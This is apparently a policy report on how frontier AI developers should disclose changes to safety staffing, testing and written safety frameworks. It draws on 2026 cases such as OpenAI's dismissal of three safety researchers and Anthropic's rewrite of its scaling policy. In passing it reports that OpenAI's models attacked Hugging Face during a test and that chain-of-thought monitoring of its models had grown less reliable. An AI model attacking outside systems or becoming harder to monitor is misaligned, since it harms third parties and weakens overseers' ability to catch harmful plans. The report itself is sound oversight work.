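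Even this bill may leave out some of the best witnesses. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill may not cover outside evaluators a company hires to test its models, or employees who report violations of state AI laws. The second gap is odd because state laws impose most of American developers' safety duties.

None of the American provisions protects disclosures to journalists or private safety groups, which mattered a great deal in the autumn of 2026.

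### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In the week of 28 September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had invited to examine the incident independently. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

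The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). For a week the public had only the company's explanation. A typical headline was CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three had not commented, and nobody outside knew what information was involved or who had received it.

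Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and also posted it online. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and gave a separate account of each dismissal. Korbak had been dealing with METR while OpenAI was still working out its rules for the investigation, and believed he had followed them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He wrote that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

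Wang's case was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

Korbak and Balesni also described their dismissals on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details, and that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He called the stated reasons a pretext, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

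OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company gave no further details in that statement. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that OpenAI strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

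Later in October, more details emerged that neither side had volunteered. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, in which someone had turned on disappearing messages. Redwood was the other group that OpenAI had allowed to examine the Hugging Face attack. A company could reasonably object to staff discussing its affairs in disappearing messages. But many people who work on sensitive subjects use that setting routinely, and its use doesn't show what the researchers shared.

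Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. According to Constantin, the letter had 11 sets of questions and a deadline of 13 November. The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information.

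"Whistleblower" may be the wrong legal term for someone who discloses information to a private group. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who explained that California protects people who go to the government or report inside their company, but not those who go to private groups. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, and there is a good argument for his view, because a broad right to share secrets with any outside group would be easy to abuse. That argument fits Korbak's situation badly, though, because OpenAI had brought METR in and made talking to it part of his job.

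### What a notice would have shown

If a law had required OpenAI to report the dismissals and its reasons for them, much as a brokerage firm does on Form U5, the company would presumably have written that three employees mishandled sensitive information. An official would probably have filed the notice away, assuming they had leaked trade secrets.

The official would not have known that one phrase covered three different complaints, one of them about an email inbox, or that two of the three people had investigated the company's worst known safety incident. That second fact was perhaps the most important for a regulator, and it was true whichever side was right about the reasons. A notice that described their duties and gave no reason would have been more useful than one that gave only OpenAI's reason.

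She also would not have learned what worried them. Korbak and colleagues wrote that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Safety staff partly rely on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to catch it planning something harmful. Korbak had investigated why this method had become less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models. That is direct evidence about safety, and the public got this account because three people lost their jobs and decided to write a letter.

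Their letter also has gaps. It doesn't mention the disappearing messages, and the writers had an obvious interest in looking careful and loyal. Reading only their account could mislead an official as badly as reading only OpenAI's. She would need both, along with the power to see the investigation file. This is why the person who leaves should be allowed to answer the company's version, as a departing auditor is.

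A compulsory notice would have helped in one way. Korbak reported that OpenAI gave him its reason only orally, and its public explanations stayed general. If OpenAI had been required to sign a specific reason, with a penalty for a false one, it would have committed itself to a claim that others could check. But it might still have chosen a vague phrase and stuck to it.

### Whether notices would help or expose whistleblowers

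A notice could be most useful as a list of people to interview. In the week of the dismissals, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and reports emerged that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. Korbak and Balesni were obvious witnesses. The authorities could find their names in the newspapers, but they won't find the name of an evaluator whose exit no reporter notices.

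A researcher who would never call the attorney general might still answer honestly if an official called her, and if she were subpoenaed, she could tell anyone who accused her of disloyalty that she was legally required to answer. But she would need to know that her secrecy agreement didn't apply. SB 53 prevents companies from using contracts to silence covered employees, but it isn't clear whether that includes former employees. Any rule on notices should explicitly extend this protection to them.

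One objection is that notices would make whistleblowers easier to identify. The risk comes from how the regulator follows up, since the company wrote the notice and already knows who has left. If an official interviews one former employee and then demands the records of one biology test, the company can easily guess who talked, because safety teams are small and perhaps only two or three people knew about the test.

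The regulator can reduce this risk by interviewing everyone on the list and asking them all the same questions. Suppose eight people leave a company's safety teams in a year and one of them reports a skipped test. If the regulator has interviewed all eight, the interviews don't reveal who reported it. That person is easier to identify if only two of the eight worked on the test, so the regulator should also ask for the records of several tests at once. Any written statement from a leaver should go straight to the regulator, since a form that passes through the company's lawyers would deter the people with the most to say.

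Routine interviews would take little staff time. If the rule covered 20 people at each of a dozen companies, and a quarter of them left every year, there would be 60 interviews. At two days each, including the write-up, they would take 120 working days, which is less than a year's work for one full-time official. The state may struggle to find an official who understands frontier models, however.

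Interviews with departing employees would still miss everyone who stays. The two employees who warned OpenAI about its monitoring would not have been on any list of departures at the time. A regulator could have heard from them in time only if they had come forward or if it had also been interviewing current staff.

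## Which changes to safety policies should be reported, and in what form

A regulator can check changes to a written safety policy without interviewing anyone, because the old and new versions are usually both public. But most readers rely on the company's own summary of what changed, and these summaries leave out a lot. Companies should therefore have to list each important change and state whether it makes a commitment stronger or weaker. Changes in how a company tests and approves its models are harder to cover because there may be no text to compare, so a rule has to define them by things that someone can count or date.

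### How much of a revision companies explain

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much a reader could learn about a revision to a safety framework from the company's own account of it. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

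A commitment here is any statement that commits the company to a practice, whether the company "must" do something or only "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments that appeared only in the new version counted as additions.

Zhu treated a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what it must do after a given test result. Rewording a commitment is therefore material if it replaces "will" with "may", but not if the commitment stays equally strong. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

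Zhu then checked each material change against the company's changelog or announcement. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it was silent. The study has two measures, which differ in how they treat partial announcements:

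strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

xAI published no account of its four revisions, which leaves eight pairs with 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and were silent about 118. The strict rate is therefore 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. On the strict measure, the rate for individual revisions ranged from 48 percent for one of Google DeepMind's to 86 percent for Microsoft's.

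Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 75 percent weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, so on its own it can exaggerate how quickly the frameworks are getting weaker. With the new commitments included, about 48 percent of all material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. So companies mentioned the subject of a commitment about as often when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they weakened it. The gap is also less certain than the study's significance test suggests, because the test treats each change as independent, while the same people usually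 write all the changes in a revision.

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu reviewed it, and the later checks used other runs and versions of Claude. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Two of the later models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

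The lenient rate is especially sensitive to how disputed cases are judged. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after Zhu re-examined them, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The study also gives every material change equal weight, so a longer gap between policy reviews counts as much as dropping a promise to stop training. Nobody has made the same measurement in another industry, so it isn't clear whether 64 percent is unusually high.

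### Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy

The largest revision in the study is Anthropic's move from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes: Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Of these changes, 58 were silent on the strict measure and 27 on the lenient one.

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place and, as a last resort, to delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations: when the company has a clear lead over its competitors, and when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good protections and its own are worse.

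Anthropic's announcement gives several reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and a single company might be unable to meet the security requirements for future models. Anthropic could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

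Its central argument, which the new policy sets out more fully, is that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI develops. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also added a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models.

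GovAI's researchers at first disliked Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, mostly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but they came to see it more positively. They thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also pointed out that a footnote in the old policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar protections. The company did not lower the protections it already had in place.

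But even a good explanation can leave unclear what changed. Though Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "pause", Zhu counted the loss of the pause commitment as announced because the company wrote that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". That is a generous reading, and a stricter one would have added to the number of unannounced changes.

Zhu classed some of Anthropic's changes as silent. For example, the company dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document without mentioning the move in its account of the changes. GovAI noticed that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks and cyber operations from the policy, and had to guess why.

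Comparing the two texts shows other changes that the announcement doesn't mention. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In version 3.0, it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections but gives no staffing figure. Anthropic also dropped a promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. That promise may have been obsolete, since some of its models already needed more, but a line in a changelog could have explained this.

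The announcement also left out at least one improvement: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. A complete list of changes would have helped Anthropic as well as its critics.

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to record any differences from the previous version in a change log. The two-sentence entry for version 3.0 calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which seems to fall short of that promise. Anthropic has since published marked-up copies of its smaller updates, but not of this one. A marked-up copy would have been mostly crossed-out text, so a list matching each old commitment to its replacement would have been much more useful.

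### Four ways to report the same change

Microsoft's 2026 revision of its framework changed how often the company discusses possible improvements to it, from every six months to at least every twelve months. The table shows how four kinds of account could report this change. The justification is Microsoft's actual changelog entry, as quoted by Zhu, and the other entries are invented.

| Form | How it could report the change | What the reader still has to find out |
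|---|---|---|
| Justification | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" | Whether reviews are now more or less frequent |
| Narrative | "As the field matures, we have refined how we keep this framework current" | What changed |
| Itemised list with direction | "Framework review: was every six months, now at least every twelve. Weaker." | Why |
| Marked-up text | "Every six months" crossed out and "At least every twelve months" inserted | Why, and whether the company considers the change important |

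California's law requires companies only to justify changes, and the EU Code requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed. Neither makes companies identify every change. Zhu found a strict rate of 60 percent for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but there is no sign so far that companies have become clearer.

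The strict rate was 70 percent for narratives and 61 percent for itemised lists, a gap that could easily be chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit fewer changes, while longer accounts did only slightly better than shorter ones. Itemised lists were often incomplete or vague. OpenAI's list had twelve items for 42 material changes, and none mentioned that a promise to keep enabling "external research and government access" had become discretionary.

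Some descriptions of policy changes were misleading. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in a revision that made one of them less precise. The old threshold for AI speeding up AI research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". Meta was much clearer about a more important change, stating in its changelog that the measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

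Marked-up text shows every edit, but readers have to work out which ones matter. Zhu tested this on Anthropic's update of its safety policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. The marked-up copy had 15 edits. Six were editorial, and the other nine produced five material changes, four of which weakened a commitment and one of which added a new one. Anthropic had described the update as two clarifications that did not significantly change the policy's substance, plus smaller edits for style and clarity. On the strict measure, someone who read only this description would have missed two of the five changes. The marked-up copy showed both, but not whether they made the policy stronger or weaker.

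### A duty to list every material change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Zhu thinks a marked-up copy would be enough to comply. It would be better to require both a list and a marked-up copy, because a company that published only the copy could leave readers to find a few important changes among hundreds of edits. Readers could use the copy to check whether the company had left any important changes off the list.

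Such a list would be especially useful for changes to who makes decisions. Governance commitments had the highest strict rate of the study's nine categories, at 78 percent. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". The people on the councils might still do the same work, but outsiders could no longer tell from the framework which bodies had to be involved.

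The paperwork would take little staff time. The median revision in the study had about 33 material changes. If each took an hour to write up and an hour for a lawyer to check, the list of changes would take about 66 hours. The list for Anthropic's rewrite would have taken 172 hours, or about a month of one person's time. Software can produce the marked-up copy in minutes.

A bigger drawback is that companies would have to label some of their own changes as weakening their safety policies. This would invite bad headlines, and lawyers could quote the label in court. A company might respond by delaying a sensible revision, or by writing a framework with fewer and vaguer commitments so that it had less to report later. The second response is more worrying because SB 53 already gives companies a reason to be vague.

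Some changes also don't clearly strengthen or weaken a policy. In 2024 Anthropic replaced pre-specified tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far from its danger thresholds. This gave the company more freedom, but it also shifted the burden of proof towards showing that the model was safe. Companies should be able to label such changes as mixed and explain why in a sentence. Of the 230 changes that Zhu counted as weakenings, 54 also strengthened the policy in some way, so companies would use this label regularly.

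The duty is useful because it commits the company to its own description of each change. If a company has labelled a change as neutral and later relies on it to skip a test, a regulator can ask it to explain the label. Anyone, including the European AI Office, could compare the two public documents, and AI models now make this easy, but an outsider's comparison doesn't commit the company to anything.

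Readers also need access to both versions to compare them. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its separate compliance framework from the site that hosts it, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check them. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a revised file under the same version number. According to Zhu, the new text no longer covered models that only matched the most capable existing ones. A rule should require companies to keep old versions public and give every changed text a new version number.

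### Changes that appear in no published text

Without changing its safety framework, a company can give testers less time, change who approves releases, or cut the computing power for safety research. A rule that required companies to report "weaker testing" would work poorly, because a company could always argue that its testing was as good as before. The table lists proposed definitions of reportable changes, based on records that a developer could easily keep.

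| Change | What the company records | When it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter testing | For each risk in the framework, the days between testers receiving the version to be released and the release decision | The time is less than half of what it was for the last comparable model, or less than the framework promises |
| New release approver | The posts and people who must agree before a release | Any of them changes, even temporarily |
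| Lost power to delay | Everyone whose refusal stops a release, and any written objections to it | Someone loses that power, or a release goes ahead over a written objection from someone responsible for safety |
| Less computing power | Safety work's share of all the computing power the company uses each quarter | The share falls by a third from its average over the past year, or below a public promise |

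The cut-offs of a half and a third are arbitrary, and a regulator could adjust them after seeing a year of figures.

OpenAI is the best-known example of a company shortening its safety testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model concerned as o3.

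Less time doesn't always mean worse tests. A company may have automated them, or the model may be only slightly more capable than the last, so a report should leave room for an explanation. The definition also has to specify which version of the model the testers had, because a company could otherwise start counting months earlier, when they had a version that it later changed.

Anthropic has shown that companies can report lapses of this kind themselves. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The missing techniques mattered more than the delay, which was trivial, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal. A duty to report such exceptions would resemble the duty to report waivers from a code of ethics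 under Item 5.05 of Form 8-K.

**A new release approver.** There seems to be no clear public example of a developer changing who approves releases without changing its framework. This may be because outsiders rarely know who approves releases, or even who advises on them, as Sandhini Agarwal's departure from OpenAI showed. This definition is the easiest of the four to apply because it doesn't require judging whether the new approver is better or worse.

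The loss of someone's power to delay a release would probably be the most important change to report, and it is also the hardest to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies keep a lot of discretion over major decisions and don't make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. If a framework doesn't identify who can stop a release, outsiders won't notice when that person loses the power to do so.

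The closest documented example is in Anthropic's rewrite. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a decision to deploy a model with the board and the Trust before going ahead. Under version 3.0, they normally share a risk report only after approving it, and the reports don't come out with each new model. The directors couldn't veto a release under the old procedure, but they could object before it happened. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the change.

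If companies must report overruled objections to the government, managers may pressure staff to raise concerns orally or to call them "questions". Companies could instead ask each person responsible for safety to record a yes or no before every release, so that nobody has to decide whether to create a written record.

**Less computing power.** Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, so a company can restrict their work without dismissing anyone. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that the team never got close to that amount. Managers also repeatedly turned down its requests for extra capacity. The New Yorker later reported, according to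 Tech Brew, that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware.

Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said the team had struggled from the start. The sources also said that when Ilya Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its share of resources. If they are right, his departure affected the team's resources, and a notice that he had left would not have shown that.

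The share of computing power spent on safety is difficult to measure because some research makes models both safer and more useful, and a company could relabel it as safety work to improve its figures. The share can also fall while the amount grows, if the company is buying chips quickly. Companies should therefore report both the share and the amount, and use the same definition of safety work every quarter. They should report these numbers confidentially to a regulator, because competitors would learn a lot from them.

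OpenAI's promise also shows why a report should give figures, not just say whether the company is keeping its word. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until 2026 and still reported that it was on track.

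## Drafting the rule and testing it on real cases

A drafter must decide which companies, people and events the rule covers, who receives a notice and how soon, what the notice contains, and when the public sees it. The covered people are the hardest to define, because AI companies have no standard safety roles and can rename or abolish the ones they have.

### Which companies

SB 53's large frontier developers are the obvious group to start with. They already send California regular summaries of their risk assessments, so a staffing report could go to the state on the same schedule.

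That leaves out a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model but has nothing to sell yet. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because its definition also sets a minimum revenue. A test based on spending alone would close the gap. Including every company above the computing threshold would be a mistake, because in a company with three safety researchers, everyone would know whom a notice was about, and one ordinary resignation could leave a post empty for months.

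The rule also has to apply to the part of a company that builds the models. Otherwise it would miss Google DeepMind, as Form 8-K's item on departing officers does.

### Which people

Airlines have to report changes in five listed posts. That list is easy to enforce because every large airline has the same five, but a similar list would work badly for AI companies. OpenAI has assigned its work on catastrophic risk to a head of Preparedness, then to several teams without a head, then to a new head, and then to several research leaders under the head of safety. A rule that listed the head of Preparedness would have applied to nobody for about ten months.

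Another option is to cover anyone who can delay a release. This gets closer to what matters, and a company can't avoid it by changing a title. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, so a strict reading of the rule might cover nobody there who works on safety, while a loose reading would include an engineer who can postpone a launch because the servers are failing. The rule should therefore cover anyone whose approval or advice on safety the company's own procedure requires before a release.

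The best starting point is a register of safety responsibilities, like the nuclear industry's baseline. The law would list the responsibilities, such as testing for biological risk or investigating incidents, and the company would record who holds each one. If the company abolished a post, it would still have to say who had taken over the work. It could name a junior employee for an important responsibility, but the regulator would see that.

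The register would take some effort to set up. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes reports on the models that companies use internally, and estimates that most of the cost would come from building the first inventory. The same is probably true of the register. If a company can't easily list who tests its models for biological risk, that is a more serious problem than the work of compiling the list.

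### Counting departures

A rule could also require a company to give notice when its safety team loses an unusual share of its staff. The threshold has to be high enough that ordinary turnover doesn't trigger it.

Take an invented team of 40 that normally loses 15 percent of its members a year. That is six people a year, or an average of 1.5 a quarter. If the departures are independent of one another, the number in a quarter follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of unconnected events:

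probability of exactly k departures = e^(−1.5) × 1.5^k / k!

For zero, one, two, three and four departures, this gives 22.3, 33.5, 25.1, 12.6 and 4.7 percent. These add up to about 98.1 percent, so five or more people leave by chance in about 1.9 percent of quarters. Six companies with a team like this have 24 team-quarters a year, which means 0.45 false alarms a year, or roughly one every two years.

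The table compares this threshold with others. The last column shows how often each would be reached if turnover had doubled to 30 percent a year.

| Departures needed in a quarter | Chance at normal turnover | False alarms at six companies | Chance if turnover has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 19% | Four or five a year | 58% |
| 4 or more | 6.6% | Three every two years | 35% |
| 5 or more | 1.9% | One every two years | 18% |
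| 6 or more | 0.4% | One every nine years | 8% |

A threshold of five therefore produces few false alarms but misses many real increases in turnover. Even if turnover stayed at double the normal rate for a whole year, the chance of reaching the threshold in at least one quarter would be only 56 percent. Lowering the threshold to three would catch most of these cases, but the regulator would receive four or five false alarms a year.

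The calculation also underestimates false alarms, because departures are often connected. Suppose the average is still 1.5 a quarter but people always leave in pairs, perhaps because a rival hires two colleagues together. The chance of five or more departures then rises to about 4 percent, and the six companies together produce about one false alarm a year.

A fixed percentage would treat small teams unfairly. Losing five people from a team of 40 is a 12.5 percent loss, and so is losing one person from a team of eight. At the same turnover, a team of eight loses at least one member in about 26 percent of quarters. A rule would need a separate threshold for each team size, and a company could still keep its percentage down by counting more people as safety staff.

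These problems make the count a poor trigger for a public notice. It belongs in a quarterly report, where a regulator can follow the trend and ask about a bad quarter. The report should also include the number of people who joined, since a team that lost five people and hired eight is in a different position from one that lost five and hired nobody.

### Which events, and how soon

A rule that covers only departures would be too narrow, because the changes that took longest to become known were mostly reassignments. The company should report any change in who holds a responsibility, whatever the cause. It should also report when it creates, merges, splits or closes a team that holds one, or puts the team under a different manager. With this wording, a company wouldn't have to decide whether it had "disbanded" a team.

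The paper on internal deployments compares reports triggered by events with reports on a fixed schedule. A schedule is easier to enforce, while event reports can be more informative but depend on companies to notice their own changes. The paper recommends combining the two, with a report due after any significant change or after 90 days, whichever comes first. It leaves the definition of "significant" mostly to later work, but mentions a proposal by Delaney and colleagues that a company should update its report when something invalidates its published argument that a model is safe.

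That idea is useful for staffing. If a company has argued that a model is safe partly because a team monitors it, the argument may no longer hold once most of the team has left. Only the company could judge this at first, so it would be a weak trigger. It works better as a question on the form about whether the company still stands by its latest published risk assessment, because a yes would be hard to take back later.

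The month's notice that nuclear companies give before a significant reorganisation would be impractical here. SB 53 requires a report within 24 hours when a safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but an empty post is rarely that urgent. Five business days is a reasonable compromise, and companies that have signed the EU Code already have to meet that deadline for framework updates.

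If the company plans to release a model within those five days, it should have to file before the release. "Release" should include extensive use inside the company. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model this way. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

### What the notice contains

The most useful item is the name of the person who has taken over each responsibility, or a statement that nobody has. The regulator also needs to know whether the previous holder resigned, moved to another job or was dismissed.

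Requiring reasons for departures is more difficult. If the law requires one for every resignation, most will be bland and some will be private. But when a company dismisses someone, it made the decision and must know why, so it should have to give the regulator a reason specific enough to check and give the dismissed person a copy.

Exit statements should be optional and go straight to the regulator. The form should have questions about specific events, such as a skipped test or an objection that managers overruled, because a general question about safety would attract answers that apply to the whole industry. NPR reported that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. Many departing employees will therefore hold that view wherever they worked.

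### Who is told, and when it becomes public

If every notice is public from the start, no official can withhold it, and outside experts can spot a pattern that a small agency misses. But companies will then write as little as possible. The paper on internal deployments warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage a developer from examining its own practices closely, and that developers might point to competitors with weaker governance to justify their own. A public list of vacancies would make that easy, because a company with nobody in charge of cyber testing could point out that a rival's post had been empty for longer.

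A confidential notice can include names, reasons and gaps that an attacker might exploit. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient must keep the information secret, understand it, have the resources and legal power to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. New York's new office has legal power and fee income, but it has yet to show that it can hire people who understand frontier models. It could ask for help from the American and British government institutes that test AI systems, which have already found weaknesses in safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI.

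Kolt and colleagues also propose sharing information about a company's internal governance with other participating developers. Sharing safety lessons makes sense, but sharing staffing notices would show rivals whom to recruit.

The main weakness of a purely confidential system is that the public can't tell whether the regulator has done anything. If a testing post stayed empty for a year, only the company and a few officials would know.

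In a two-stage system, the company tells the regulator everything within five business days, and the regulator publishes a short notice five business days later. The public notice gives the responsibility, the post that now holds it and the date, without names or reasons. The delay gives the regulator time to ask questions before the change is in the news, and gives the company time to tell its staff. The paper on internal deployments suggests a similar delay for details of how internal models relate to public ones, with auditors and regulators seeing them first.

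The delay would give insiders at a listed company two weeks to trade on the news, compared with four business days under Form 8-K. The company could reduce this problem by publishing earlier. Reporters would also often publish the news first, and the public notice would then confirm or correct their stories. The two-stage system is still better than either alternative, because companies can be frank with the regulator and the public still finds out eventually.

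### A model rule

The following draft combines these choices with the duties on policy and process changes.

1. This rule applies to every large frontier developer, including one that belongs to a larger company. "Release" includes extensive use of a model inside the company.
2. The company keeps a register of who holds each of these responsibilities: testing for each risk in its safety framework; choosing and checking safeguards; monitoring models during testing and internal use; advising on, approving or stopping a release on safety grounds; investigating safety incidents; and dealing with outside evaluators. It lists each person's manager and deputy.
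3. Every three months the company sends the regulator the register, the number of people who work on each responsibility, how many joined and left, and the computing power it used for safety work.
4. The company notifies the regulator within five business days if anyone in the register gives notice, loses the job, gives up a responsibility or is away for more than 20 business days. It does the same if it creates, merges, splits or closes a team that holds a responsibility, or changes the team's manager.
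5. The company also reports within five business days if it dismisses anyone who investigated a safety incident or dealt with an outside evaluator in the past year, or if it releases a model over a written safety objection or after less than half the usual testing time.
6. In each notice the company states what changed and when, who now holds each affected responsibility, and whether it still stands by its latest published risk assessment. It gives a specific reason for any dismissal. If it plans a release before the notice is due, it files the notice first.
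7. The company gives each person a copy of what it has written about them, and they may send the regulator a correction.
8. Anyone who leaves the company or gives up a safety responsibility may send the regulator a confidential statement. The company may not ask to see it, and no contract may forbid it.
9. Ten business days after a change in who holds or manages a responsibility, the regulator publishes the responsibility, the date and the post that now holds it. It may wait up to 30 days longer if publication would reveal a security weakness.
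10. When the company changes a public commitment about catastrophic risk, in any document, it publishes a marked-up copy and a list of every material change. For each one it states whether the commitment became stronger, weaker or both. It does this by the day the change takes effect.

The penalties could distinguish between clear-cut events and those that require judgement, as Form 8-K does. Companies could have until the quarterly report to correct honest mistakes.

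The number of notices should be manageable. Suppose each of six companies has 20 people in its register, and in a year a quarter of them leave and another quarter change jobs internally. The regulator would receive 60 notices a year about individuals, or slightly more than one a week.

Clause 10 covers "any document" because a rule that covered only the framework required by SB 53 might miss changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the policy most people read. Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and says in version 3.4 that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks (Anthropic, July 2026).

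### Five test cases

The table applies the model rule to five cases from 2026, as if the rule had been in force all year. Two dates depend on the assumptions that Johannes Heidecke gave notice on Monday 6 July and that the Preparedness change took effect on Friday 31 July.

| Case | Would the company report it? | When | What an outsider would have learned beyond what was known |
|---|---|---|---|
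| OpenAI reorganises Preparedness | Yes | Regulator by 7 August, public by 14 August | Which post was responsible for each risk, and whom the research leaders reported to |
| OpenAI's head of safety leaves | Yes, along with the new reporting line | Regulator by 13 July, public by 20 July | Public: who took over each of his responsibilities. Regulator: also whether he had resigned |
| Coxon resigns from Anthropic | No | Never | Nothing |
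| OpenAI dismisses Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Yes for Korbak and Balesni; for Wang only if she was in the register | Regulator by 8 October, public by mid-October | Public: who now dealt with METR. Regulator: also a specific reason for each reported dismissal |
| Anthropic rewrites its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Public by 24 February | A full list of 86 material changes, 58 of which Anthropic's own account left out or left unclear |

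The public would have learned the basic facts little sooner under the rule, so its benefit would have come mostly from the details in the notices. WIRED reported Heidecke's exit ten days before the public notice would have been due, and the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals about two weeks ahead of the notice about them. In the Preparedness case, the public notice would have appeared at about the same time as the Financial Times report, though the regulator would have known roughly a week earlier.

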